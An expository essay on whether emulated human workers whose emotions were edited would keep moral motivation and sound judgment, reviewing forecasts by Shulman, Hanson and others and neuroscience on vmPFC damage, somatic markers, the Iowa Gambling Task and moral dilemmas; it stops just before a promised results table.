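# Whether a mind with emotions removed keeps its moral motivation and sound judgment

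## Proposals to edit the emotions of emulated workers

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists and philosophers have worked out what might follow if somebody did, because an employer could copy, pause, restart and alter a mind that runs as software. An emulated worker is a brain emulation, usually one of many copies, run to do a job. Some writers expect employers to alter these workers so that they work better. Boredom, fear and grief all interrupt work, so they seem to be candidates for removal. An emotion edit is a deliberate change that removes or weakens one kind of emotional response. There is no direct evidence on whether a person altered in this way would still care about others and manage their own affairs sensibly. The nearest evidence comes from living people whose emotions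 have been changed by injury, illness, medication or training.

That evidence is relevant to emulations because they do more than imitate a brain's outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches those outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report having none. A diary model can also produce sentences about fear without anything inside it that functions as fear. An emulation of a fearful person would contain a working copy of whatever in that brain produces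 the fear, along with everything that depends on it, so what happens to people when those parts fail is a fair guide to what would happen to a faithful copy.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains and models that reproduced some known activity of fly circuits, but no method could record individual spikes from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, according to MxSchons' *Press & Media* page for the same study. After a new fly map set off a wave of online demonstrations, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reminded readers in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

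### What the authors expect

Carl Shulman (2010) observes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that human output varies widely with fatigue, distraction and boredom with repetitive tasks, and stops during sleep. An employer who regularly saved an emulated worker's state could find the moment when the worker performed best, run a copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The method avoids fatigue and boredom without changing the worker's mind, since each copy is deleted before either sets in.

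Shulman also suggests that programmers could alter the emulation itself to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but thinks a few might raise its output. Programmers would work by trial and error on a scale no human laboratory could attempt, altering many copies, measuring their performance, deleting the failures and building the next generation from the best. Boredom is the only emotion he names as a hindrance to work. It is natural to infer from his paper that an employer would use the simulated drugs or surgery against boredom, but he does not say so.

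The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful about how much anyone could alter. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) expects only "a limited set of tweaks", because people will still understand brains poorly when they first copy them. As he explained in Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the builders of an em need to know how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement works. They could therefore run a mind without knowing which part of it they could safely cut. The set of tweaks could still be large, since Hanson's argument about wages assumes a thousand useful ones. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely, and more likely to have weaker inclinations toward things such as art, sex and parenting.

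He writes in the book's opening chapters that ems can be "happy or sad, eager or tired, fearful or hopeful, proud or shamed", and almost all of them stay near the range of human variation. He expects them to be less neurotic than people today, but he attributes this to employers choosing productive people to copy and to ems being older on average. An em with many living copies worries less about its own ending and more about "mind theft", in which a thief takes a copy of its mental state and could torture it.

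In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether the makers of an emulation could steer its motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. He leaves open whether this would be precise enough to make a much more powerful mind safe. He is concerned there with safety and with motives in general, and hardly at all with output. Elsewhere in the book he asks how emulated workers would feel. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes from an online reading group, he is uncertain. He thinks employers would probably select people who like work, and that injury and other present sources of misery would be absent, but that it is not obvious a mind working all the time would be happy.

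Bryan Caplan (2016), reviewing Hanson's book on Econlib, thinks Hanson has overlooked a simpler option, which is that employers who can choose whom to copy will choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Caplan also expects employers to use fear to motivate workers, which would give them a reason to leave that emotion intact. Hanson argues that pain must be a poor motivator for advanced industrial work, since employers so rarely use it now. Caplan replies that employers rarely use it because free workers would quit, that systems of slave labour used pain freely, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

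The idea of deleting fear or grief is an extrapolation from the changes that Shulman, Hanson and Caplan describe. It applies Shulman's trial and error to feelings that reduce working time. The extrapolation is reasonable enough to examine, but all three put more weight on cheaper ways to get an untroubled worker.

### Selecting, restarting and editing

An employer can select the person to copy, restart a fresh copy, or edit the emotion. The advantage of selection is that the chosen mind already works. A calm, diligent fifty-year-old has a record, and the copy keeps whatever mixture of feelings produced it. But selection cannot remove a feeling. Even the calmest clerk may be bored by the ten-thousandth invoice and will still grieve for a friend.

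Restarting a worker from a saved state removes feelings that build up over time. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes Hanson's figures for mental fatigue: performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. After an hour, a worker is about 6% below the starting level and needs six minutes to recover. An employer who deletes the tired copy and restarts the rested one saves those six minutes. Alexander applies the same method to sleep, with the example of a surgeon who sleeps for one full night and whose state the employer then saves. Each copy operates until it begins to tire, finishes the current patient and is replaced by another that has just woken up. Hanson estimates that such short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three.

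He would handle some emotional trouble the same way. Teams might replace "depressed or lovesick" ems with versions saved before the problem appeared instead of trying to cure them. This would also relieve grief, but only until the restored worker heard about the death, when it would grieve just as before.

Restarting a worker loses everything that the deleted copy had learned. In many jobs, workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers, as Hanson pointed out in the comments on Caplan's review. Shulman's remedy is to save a new state after the learning, but a state saved in the sixth month of a project also contains whatever boredom or grief the worker has by then. An emotion edit avoids this problem because it changes what the worker can feel and leaves the memories in place. The temptation to edit would therefore be strongest in long jobs that depend on accumulated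 knowledge, such as running a firm or handling a years-long negotiation, where a loss of concern or judgment could do a great deal of harm. Volunteers might not be hard to find. One participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book argued that, in a low-wage economy, some people would agree to extensive changes to their minds with almost no assurances if the alternative was starvation.

Another reader of Caplan's review proposed keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, which would leave a worker that needed no motivating. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that one could cut out to do this and "leave the rest working fine". The reader replied that people able to emulate a brain would surely understand it far better than anyone does now, and would have an endless supply of copies to experiment on. Shulman's method is worrying because it needs the copies but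 not much of the understanding. Trial and error can find an edit that raises measured output while nobody knows what else it has changed. Even the starting point, simulated psychiatric drugs, is not yet available. The drugs would have to act on the chemicals that adjust whole brain circuits, such as dopamine and serotonin, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models still largely leave this regulation out.

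Hanson has a more general reason to expect hidden drawbacks. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. If minds could be more loyal without losing anything else, we might expect them to be so already, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He also doubts that values separate easily from the rest of a large mind. The same argument applies to boredom and fear, which presumably lasted because they were useful. It is weaker where an emulated life differs from an ancestral one. A worker in a virtual office cannot fall to its death, so a dread of heights may be only a hindrance there. Still, the argument is a reason to check for collateral change, meaning an unintended change in another emotion, ability or value, before calling any edit a success.

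### Competition and errors shared by copies

Firms might not have time to check an alteration for harmful effects. Shulman describes a market in which anyone can make more workers by renting more hardware, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running a worker. A lineage of emulations with even a modest advantage in output can then outbid the others for hardware, and one that falls behind cannot cover its running costs. If an alteration raises output but also raises the risk of insanity or changed values, an employer who refuses it loses business to one who accepts it. This pressure could spread the alteration to nearly everybody, including those who thought it unwise. In Shulman's view, national regulation might not hold either, because in an economy that doubled every few weeks, a less scrupulous country would soon gain the advantage. This all depends on unrestricted copying,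 which Hanson grants that strong global coordination could limit, though he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

Every copy of an emulation begins with the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the saved state it came from. Shulman presents this as a strength, since an employer could test one template exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting the software, and then rely on all its copies. But any flaw that the tests miss would also be in every copy.

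Suppose an edit has a 1% chance of destroying a worker's concern for others. A firm that edits a thousand different people separately, with independent risks, should expect about ten damaged workers and 990 colleagues who might notice the damage. A firm that edits one person and makes a thousand copies of the result has a 99% chance of no damaged workers and a 1% chance of a thousand, with no undamaged colleague to notice. The expected number of damaged workers is ten in both firms. One bad edit could affect far more workers in Hanson's scenario, where copies of about a thousand people make up most of a population of many billions, so each person copied would account for millions of workers on average.

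### Judgment, motivation and prudence

A firm can test only for losses that it has thought of, and it will think of output first. Whether an edited mind is safe to rely on also depends on three other abilities. Moral judgment is deciding what is right or wrong, whether or not one acts on it. Moral motivation is being moved to make some sacrifice for others, or for what one judges right. Sound judgment, which philosophers often call prudence, is making practical choices that serve one's own aims over time.

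Moral judgment, moral motivation and sound judgment could each fail alone. For example, an emulated auditor might discover that a company has hidden a shortfall in its pension fund. If only her moral judgment has failed, she sees nothing wrong with hiding the shortfall, though she would give up her bonus to stop something she thought was wrong. If only her moral motivation has failed, she can explain how the concealment wrongs the pensioners, but she signs the accounts because reporting it would cost her the bonus. If only her sound judgment has failed, she recognises the wrong, reports it and loses the bonus, then puts her own retirement savings into the same fund. In all three cases, she would pass a test of how quickly and accurately she finds shortfalls in pension funds.

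Researchers who study moral judgment in people often use sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person in order to save several. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. The researchers compare how often different groups approve of the push, such as patients with a particular brain injury and healthy volunteers. Respondents give up nothing by answering, so their answers don't measure moral motivation. A "yes" is also hard to interpret, since one respondent may approve because five lives outweigh one, and another because they aren't troubled by the thought of pushing a man to his death.

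## Frontal brain damage, bodily feelings and practical decisions

A person can lose sound judgment while their intelligence stays intact. The classic case is a man known as EVR, whom the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (Colombetti, 2008) retells his history from their paper. EVR was an accountant who had become comptroller of a home-building firm by 32. He was married with two children, and his relatives called him a role model. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour along with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides. This region, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps to assign value to options.

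EVR went back to work three months later and soon entered a business partnership with a man the company had fired, apparently because of his reputation. EVR's relatives warned him against it, but he put in all his money and went bankrupt. Later employers fired him for being late and disorganised. His wife left after seventeen years of marriage. He remarried a month after the divorce, again against advice, and divorced two years later. He also struggled with small choices. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing the restaurants' seating plans, menus and management. He would not throw away dead houseplants, six broken fans or five broken television sets.

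Yet he did well on tests of intelligence and memory. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, add that he made no errors on a standard card-sorting test of flexible thinking, and that he solved social problems and ethical dilemmas posed in words about as well as healthy people. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list several other published cases with similar behaviour after vmPFC damage. Earlier writers had likened this behaviour to a mild form of psychopathy.

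### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio noticed that these patients also showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. He could find no other mental defect that would explain their decisions, so he proposed that the loss of feeling was at least part of the cause. He set out the mechanism in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996).

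Suppose an accountant's stomach tightened and his heart raced when he lost money to a charming business partner. In Damasio's account, his vmPFC stored a link between deals of this kind and that bodily state. Other parts of the cortex hold the facts of the deal, and the body can produce the state again, so the vmPFC needs to store only the link between them.

Years later another charming man proposes a partnership. As the accountant recalls the relevant facts and pictures how the deal might go, the stored link activates the amygdala, a pair of small structures deep in the temporal lobes, and other regions that control the body's emotional responses. His stomach tightens again, the parts of his brain that sense the body register the change, and the deal now seems bad. This feeling is a somatic marker, a bodily feeling that past outcomes have tied to an option and that biases choice.

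The brain can also bypass the body and directly produce the pattern of activity that a tight stomach would have caused. Damasio calls this the "as if" body loop, and he suspects that people may use it more often than the loop through the body itself. A marker can be conscious, as a feeling of alarm or attraction, or it can influence the choice without the person noticing.

In this account, markers work alongside reasoning by quickly eliminating some options, which leaves fewer to go through the slower weighing of pros and cons. Damasio argues that without markers, all the options look about equally good. A person must then either reason through each one, which is slow and error-prone, or pick at random or on impulse. Both the hours EVR spent choosing restaurants and his ruinous partnership would fit this account.

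Damasio's group had some physical evidence for the missing response. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, so it is a rough sign of arousal. Patients with vmPFC damage responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, but they did not respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters. Healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain did respond to the pictures.

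### The Iowa Gambling Task

Laboratory tests did not detect the trouble that was obvious in the patients' lives at home, so Bechara and colleagues designed a card game to reproduce it. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks, aiming to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The experimenters do not tell the player what each deck pays or that the game ends after 100 cards.

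| Deck | Gain on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 each | loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $25 to $75 each | gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | gain of $250 |

Ten cards from deck A or B bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250. Ten from C or D bring in $500 and cost $250. On average, each card from A or B loses $25 and each card from C or D earns $25. Eighty cards from A and B would use up the loan.

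Bechara and colleagues compared seven patients with vmPFC damage and a record of poor decisions, including EVR, with 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all the decks and at first favoured A and B, but later moved to C and D and finished with a profit. The patients started the same way but kept going back to A and B. According to Damasio, they lost the entire loan and had to borrow more. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the result. EVR did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, whereas five healthy people who repeated the game improved.

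The patients seemed to mind losing. After a heavy loss, they avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, but they returned to it sooner. The researchers also built a reversed version in which every card carried a penalty and the better decks made up for larger penalties with still larger occasional rewards. The patients did badly at that too, which is evidence against explaining their choices by either an excessive appetite for reward or indifference to punishment. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were guided by immediate prospects, good or bad, and called this a "myopia" for the future.

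Two later experiments also measured skin conductance. In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), Bechara's group recorded the responses of seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game. Both groups responded after wins and losses. The healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they chose a card, and more strongly when about to choose from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response, which Damasio interpreted as a somatic marker acting as an early warning.

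In 1997 the group repeated the game with ten healthy people and six patients, stopping them every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. According to *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), the healthy players began to show anticipatory responses and to favour the good decks before they could say which decks were good. About three of the ten never worked out the game but still played well, while three of the six patients worked it out but still played badly. Those three patients are the most troubling for anyone thinking of editing a worker's emotions, because asking them about the rules of the game would have revealed nothing wrong.

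### What the players knew

The claim that players' bodies reacted to the bad decks before the players knew which decks were bad depended on the researchers' questions. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) thought these were too vague to bring out everything that players knew. They ran the game with 20 healthy people and asked detailed questions from the twentieth card onward. Players who chose well could nearly always give a reasonably accurate account of what the decks paid. Because the detailed questions might have taught the players something, Maia and McClelland gave another 20 people the original questions, and this group played just as well. If players already know which decks are bad, the sweating may result from that knowledge and play no part in the decision.

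Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005, in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, that they had never required markers to be unconscious. They claimed that an emotional signal helps people act on what they know, whether or not they are aware of the signal. They also pointed out that the healthy players in Maia and McClelland's study had described the best strategy more reliably than they had followed it, so even in healthy people knowledge does not guarantee a good choice. Finally, they argued that if the anticipatory responses were merely a result of knowledge, the patients who understood the game should have had them too, but they did not.

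The reply preserves part of the theory, but Dunn and colleagues regard it as a retreat, since members of the same laboratory had earlier presented the skin responses as evidence of an unconscious signal. They add that healthy players who know the best deck may still reasonably try others to learn more. The question about the patients is harder to dismiss. Their case shows that knowledge alone does not produce the skin response, but not that the response produces the choice. The injury could have destroyed both separately, just as cutting a cable can stop a lift and put out the light above its door.

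Other experiments make it doubtful that the skin response carries the information a player needs. Tomb and colleagues (2002) altered the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Healthy players still preferred the good decks but now sweated more before choosing from them. The response seemed to follow the size of the stakes. Damasio's group answered that a marker can also signal that an option is good. That is consistent with their theory, but if the response rises for good and bad decks alike, a player cannot use it alone to decide which to pick. Crone and colleagues (2004) gave a version of the game to 96 students and divided them into three groups by performance. Only the best third sweated more before choosing from the bad decks. The middle third learned to play well without showing this difference.

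Naccache and colleagues (2005) found the opposite combination in a patient called RMB, whose left frontal lobe injury included part of the region at issue. RMB reacted normally to emotional pictures, in words and bodily response, but still failed the gambling task. One patient is limited evidence, particularly when the injury differs from EVR's. But together with Crone's middle group, RMB's case suggests that people can play badly despite having emotional responses, and that the measured responses aren't necessary for playing well.

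### The order of the cards

The decks' averages don't show how the game feels to a player. Deck B carries no penalty until the ninth card. After eight cards from it, a player is $800 ahead, twice the most that eight cards from deck D could pay. The ninth card pays $100 but costs $1,250, so the player is then $350 behind. A sensible player therefore first learns that B is the best deck and later has to unlearn it.

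Psychologists call this reversal learning, and Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2003) had found that people with vmPFC damage can have trouble with it in a simpler task. Maia and McClelland proposed that this trouble explained the patients' poor results. On this view, a patient keeps choosing deck B because he cannot drop a preference that was reasonable given the early cards. The explanation does not require bodily feelings or any special insensitivity to the distant future.

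In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues accept that some patients have this difficulty, particularly those whose damage lies towards the back of the region. But they point to patients who do very well on the card-sorting test, which also requires people to abandon a rule that used to work. They add that patients do leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it too soon. Other researchers analysed the choices with a mathematical model, which suggested that the patients gave too much weight to the latest outcome and too little to earlier ones. So a simple inability to switch probably does not explain every patient's choices.

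Bechara and colleagues then argue that reversal itself needs a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. The signal may be one, but the card game doesn't show that it is. If any signal that halts a choice counts as a marker, the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

A low score can also have causes unrelated to feeling. Bechara and colleagues agree that people with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes can fail the game because their working memory is poor. Healthy people do worse at a harder version of the game when they have to hold a string of digits in mind. Dunn and colleagues report that around one healthy adult in five chooses more cards from the bad decks than from the good, though these people presumably manage their money adequately in daily life. A poor score is a useful sign that something may be wrong with a person's choices, but it does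 not identify the cause.

### People who receive less feedback from the body

If good choices depended on changes in the body, people who had lost those changes, or could no longer feel them, should choose badly. Dunn and colleagues review several tests of this prediction. In the most striking, Heims and colleagues (2004) studied six people with pure autonomic failure, an illness in which the nerves that control heart rate, sweating and similar functions stop working, so the body no longer produces its usual automatic responses. These patients did better at the gambling task than the healthy comparison group. The study's small size could explain a failure to detect a deficit, but it does not easily explain a significant advantage.

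North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people with spinal cord damage at the sixth neck vertebra, which blocks most sensation from the body below. They did as well as healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task. By contrast, Bechara's group found mild impairment in 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals that nerves carry to the brain, but published that result only in conference abstracts. In another study, stimulating the vagus nerve, a main route from the internal organs to the brain, changed how people played somewhat but made no overall difference to their scores.

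Defenders of the theory have two replies. First, none of these conditions blocks all signals from the body, since hormones still reach the brain and it still receives signals from the facial muscles. Second, a person who has lived for years with a damaged spinal cord may have come to rely on the "as if" loop, which doesn't need signals from the body. Both replies are fair, but the second is weaker for autonomic failure. Critchley and colleagues (2003) found reduced grey matter in 15 such patients in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which represent the state of the body. Damasio includes both regions in the marker system, so the "as if" loop should have been impaired too.

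Together, the studies are strong evidence that a person can choose well without a pounding heart or sweating palms. An emulated worker with a crude simulated body might therefore keep its judgment, though all of these patients had spent years making choices with a working body before they lost its feedback. The studies cannot rule out that a purely internal stand-in for bodily feeling, the "as if" loop, helped them choose. Dunn and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to test anyone who has lost both this loop and every route of feedback from the body.

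### Two readings of the hypothesis

Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis itself. Colombetti finds two claims in Damasio's writing that predict different kinds of failure. The general claim is that preferences consist of markers, so a person who lost them could not choose anything and would dither endlessly, as EVR did over restaurants. The long-term claim is that markers are needed only to give weight to distant consequences, so a person who lost them would choose readily but badly, as EVR did when he put his savings into the partnership.

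The card game does not support the general reading. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing cards, though they take more from decks A and B than from C and D, and after avoiding a bad deck for a few turns they go back to it. People with amygdala damage also keep choosing, although they lack even the skin responses to winning and losing. A defender of the general reading can always say that some unmeasured marker guided these choices, because Damasio counts changes in the organs, muscles and hormones as markers, along with the brain's imitations of those changes. Colombetti doubts that any laboratory result could refute the general reading when markers are defined so broadly.

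The long-term reading is easier to test, but Colombetti argues that the Iowa task doesn't test it. The penalties arrive with the card, and a player who has seen enough cards can estimate what the next one is worth. A player who cared only about the next card would favour A and B while they were paying well, then switch on noticing that their average had fallen below that of C and D, as healthy players do. The patients did worse than such a player would have, so shortsightedness can't fully explain their losses. The reversed game has the same weakness, since its rewards also arrive with a card. Colombetti suggests offering choices between a small payment now and a larger one later, and checking whether bodily responses precede choices of the later payment but not of the immediate one.

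So the long-term reading is still a reasonable hypothesis, but the gambling task has not confirmed it. The general reading is false if it refers to the bodily responses that researchers have measured, and otherwise it is too vague to test.

In *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the hypothesis. The versions differ on whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and which stage of a decision they affect. Linquist and Bartol think the evidence from Damasio's own group suggests that markers don't act on the weighing of options, which patients often do well. They suggest that markers, if they matter, either alert a person that a decision is needed or prompt the person to carry it out. In their example, a girl who was once scolded for running into the road after a ball feels a jolt the next time the ball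 rolls that way, which makes her stop and think about traffic.

This would explain a good deal about EVR. Eslinger and Damasio had observed in 1985 that a laboratory problem comes with its premises already sorted and put into words. Outside the laboratory, the relevant facts arrive at different times and in different forms, and a person has to recognize that together they make up a problem. EVR could answer the question "should a man put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner?" but fail to see that he was facing it, or see it and not be moved to act. The reports of his case do not show which of these happened.

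### Damage to valuation

The behavioural finding is much better supported than Damasio's theory about the body. Patients with vmPFC damage tend to make poor choices in their own lives and in the gambling task, sometimes even when they know the choices are poor. Other laboratories have replicated these results more often than not, although the Iowa group's studies were small and some of the injuries extended beyond the vmPFC. The most likely explanation is that the damage disrupts the system that assigns value to options, or the link between that value and action. This claim is weaker than Damasio's because a brain might assign value without any feeling in the body.

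Bechara and colleagues mention tasks in which vmPFC patients, without the usual emotional reactions, decide better than healthy people, and they accept that emotion can mislead. An employer could find that a worker whose emotions had been removed did better on such a task, and because of that result put the worker in charge of its own affairs or the firm's.

EVR's surgeons removed tissue that deals with options of every kind, whereas an edit to boredom or grief would be aimed at one response. His case therefore does not show that removing grief would ruin a person's judgment. It does suggest that checking whether an edit has accidentally damaged valuation requires more than asking what a sensible person would do, because EVR answered such questions well. The edited worker would need to spend months handling its own money and commitments, with nobody pointing out when a decision was due.

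## Frontal brain damage, moral judgment and concern for others

EVR could solve ethical dilemmas posed in words about as well as healthy people, so vmPFC damage seemed to spare moral judgment, but a difference appeared with harder dilemmas. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 written scenarios to six people with vmPFC damage on both sides acquired as adults, twelve healthy people, and twelve patients whose injuries had spared the areas thought to matter most for emotion.

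The six patients had normal mood and IQs between 84 and 143, but none showed the usual skin response to emotional pictures. A neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt, using interviews and reports from their families. Five of the six received the worst possible rating on all three.

### Personal harm for a greater good

Eighteen of the scenarios raised no moral issue. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, in which the respondent would harm somebody directly, as in the footbridge case. If emotion helps to produce moral judgments, the patients should differ from other people mainly on the personal dilemmas. If people judge first and the emotion follows, the patients should answer normally throughout.

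The patients differed from the comparison groups only on some of the 21 personal dilemmas. Eight were easy, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Almost everyone in the comparison groups refused to do that, and so did every patient. The other 13, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people, divided the comparison groups. On these, the odds that a patient said yes were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person and 5.4 times the odds for a patient with brain damage elsewhere. If half of healthy people said yes to a dilemma, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 82% of the patients did.

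Six patients are too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely, and the difference from healthy people only just reached statistical significance. The direction of the difference is more certain, because the patients said yes more often than either comparison group on all 13 dilemmas. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, a review, lists two other studies in which patients with vmPFC damage were more willing than other people to accept harm to one person to benefit several. The pattern also appears in dilemmas about indirect harm to the respondent's own family, such as letting relatives come to harm to save a group of strangers.

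Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fall back on rules they learned before the injury. In an easy dilemma, the rule against harming people for one's own convenience decides the answer without any need for feeling. In a hard one, a rule against killing conflicts with a rule in favour of saving more lives. Most people's horror at the act pulls them towards the first rule, but the patients don't feel that horror.

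### The dispute over "utilitarian" answers

A utilitarian judges actions by the total welfare they produce. In *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected that the 2007 study by Koenigs and colleagues had not properly tested for utilitarian judgment. The study had separated easy dilemmas from hard ones by how much people agreed and how long they took to answer, without considering the dilemmas' content. Kahane and Shackel had five professional moral philosophers sort the scenarios by content. The philosophers found a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option in only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones. Eight of the 13 hard dilemmas offered such a choice, as did two of the easy ones.

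Koenigs and colleagues replied by reanalysing their data with the philosophers' categories. In the 15 dilemmas that offered a utilitarian option, the patients with frontal damage chose it 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for the other patients. In nine dilemmas that set self-interest against duty, the patients with frontal damage approved of the selfish act 6% of the time, compared with 2% and 10% for the comparison groups, differences small enough to be due to chance.

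This answers the complaint about sorting, but it doesn't show that the patients think like utilitarians, since a "yes" may still come from indifference to the victim. The nine selfish dilemmas show that the patients don't approve of every harm, but a person can refuse to harm someone by applying a rule, without caring about the victim. Because the researchers asked "Would you...?", a patient may have been predicting what he would do instead of judging what was right.

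Kahane and Shackel also noticed that people had rated the easy and hard dilemmas as about equally emotional. They asked why, if missing emotion explains the patients' answers, the patients answered the easy ones normally. The researchers who had tested the patients replied that emotion makes a difference only when the rules don't settle the answer. That is plausible and fits EVR's good results on simpler problems, but in 2008 the researchers admitted that nobody had yet recorded bodily responses while patients considered the dilemmas.

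Moretto and colleagues later did so. According to *Practical Implications*, healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma were less likely to endorse the harm, while patients with vmPFC damage endorsed it without any such response. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes that is essential for memory, had stronger bodily responses than healthy people and approved of the sacrifice less often. Together, the two results make it likely that emotion affects the answers. As with the gambling task, though, an injury could change the skin response and the judgment separately.

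vmPFC damage also impairs moral judgment outside the hard dilemmas about saving the greater number. Suppose a clerk puts what she believes is poison in a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. Most people would condemn her. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) studied judgments about such failed attempts in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, this line of work finds that patients with vmPFC damage judge mostly by what happened and give too little weight to what the person intended. An emulated auditor with a similar defect might dismiss a colleague's attempted fraud if the bank had stopped the payment.

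### Anger at unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, patients with the same kind of damage do not behave like the cool, calculating people the dilemma results suggest. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Even a very small offer is worth more than nothing, but people often reject low offers, apparently because they resent them. In *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had patients and comparison groups respond to 22 proposals for dividing $10, each from a different person. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did.

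If the damage simply dulled emotion, we would expect the patients to have taken the money. Koenigs and colleagues point out that these patients are unemotional in most circumstances but quick to anger when frustrated or provoked. The dilemmas were about imaginary harm to strangers, whereas the game involved the patients' own money and an insult to them. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review from 2008, also stresses that only the game had real consequences.

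*Why are VMPFC Patients More Utilitarian?* (Greene, 2007) explains these patients' answers to the dilemmas with the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to the theory, automatic emotional responses lead people to disapprove of killing one person to save several, and slower, deliberate reasoning leads them to approve. An injury that weakens the emotional response therefore makes approval more likely. Greene says that the theory does not depend on the division into personal and impersonal dilemmas, so faults in that division do not refute it. The theory can also explain the ultimatum game results, because anger at a low offer is an automatic response too, but it needs the extra assumption that the injury leaves anger intact or weakens control of it, which would lead to more rejections.

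That assumption is central to the rival explanation by Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007) in *Response to Greene*. They divide emotions by function, with guilt, compassion and empathy depending on the vmPFC, and anger and indignation depending more on areas further to the side. Scientific American's *When morality is hard to like* gives the same explanation. On this view, compassion already combines feeling with thought, since it includes sadness, attachment and an estimate of what will happen to somebody. They argue that the patients push the man because they have lost concern for him, and reject the $1 because they can still get angry.

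Greene and Moll disagree about whether reasoning and emotion compete, and the two sets of results cannot settle that. Both accounts depend on some emotions surviving while others weaken, and Moll explains the results by this alone. This selective loss also fits the patients' behaviour at home better than a general loss of feeling does. One objection is that the injury affects valuation, so the patients may reject $1 because money matters less to them. But in the best study of their motivation, patients worked as hard as other people to earn money for themselves, which is some evidence against this.

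### Effort on behalf of another person

None of the dilemma studies measured moral motivation, but Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) measured something much closer to it in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. They tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, an unusually large group for such a rare injury, along with 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people.

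Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as possible so that the researchers could set the effort levels to that person's strength. On each turn, the participant could rest for one credit or work for two to ten credits by squeezing at 30% to 70% of full strength for at least one second. The credits became real money, which went to the participant on half the turns and to another, anonymous participant on the other half. Helping took effort but no money, so a wish to keep money could not explain a refusal, as it could in many economic games.

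The table gives the results of the vmPFC patients as a multiple of each comparison group's result, so 1.00 means no difference.
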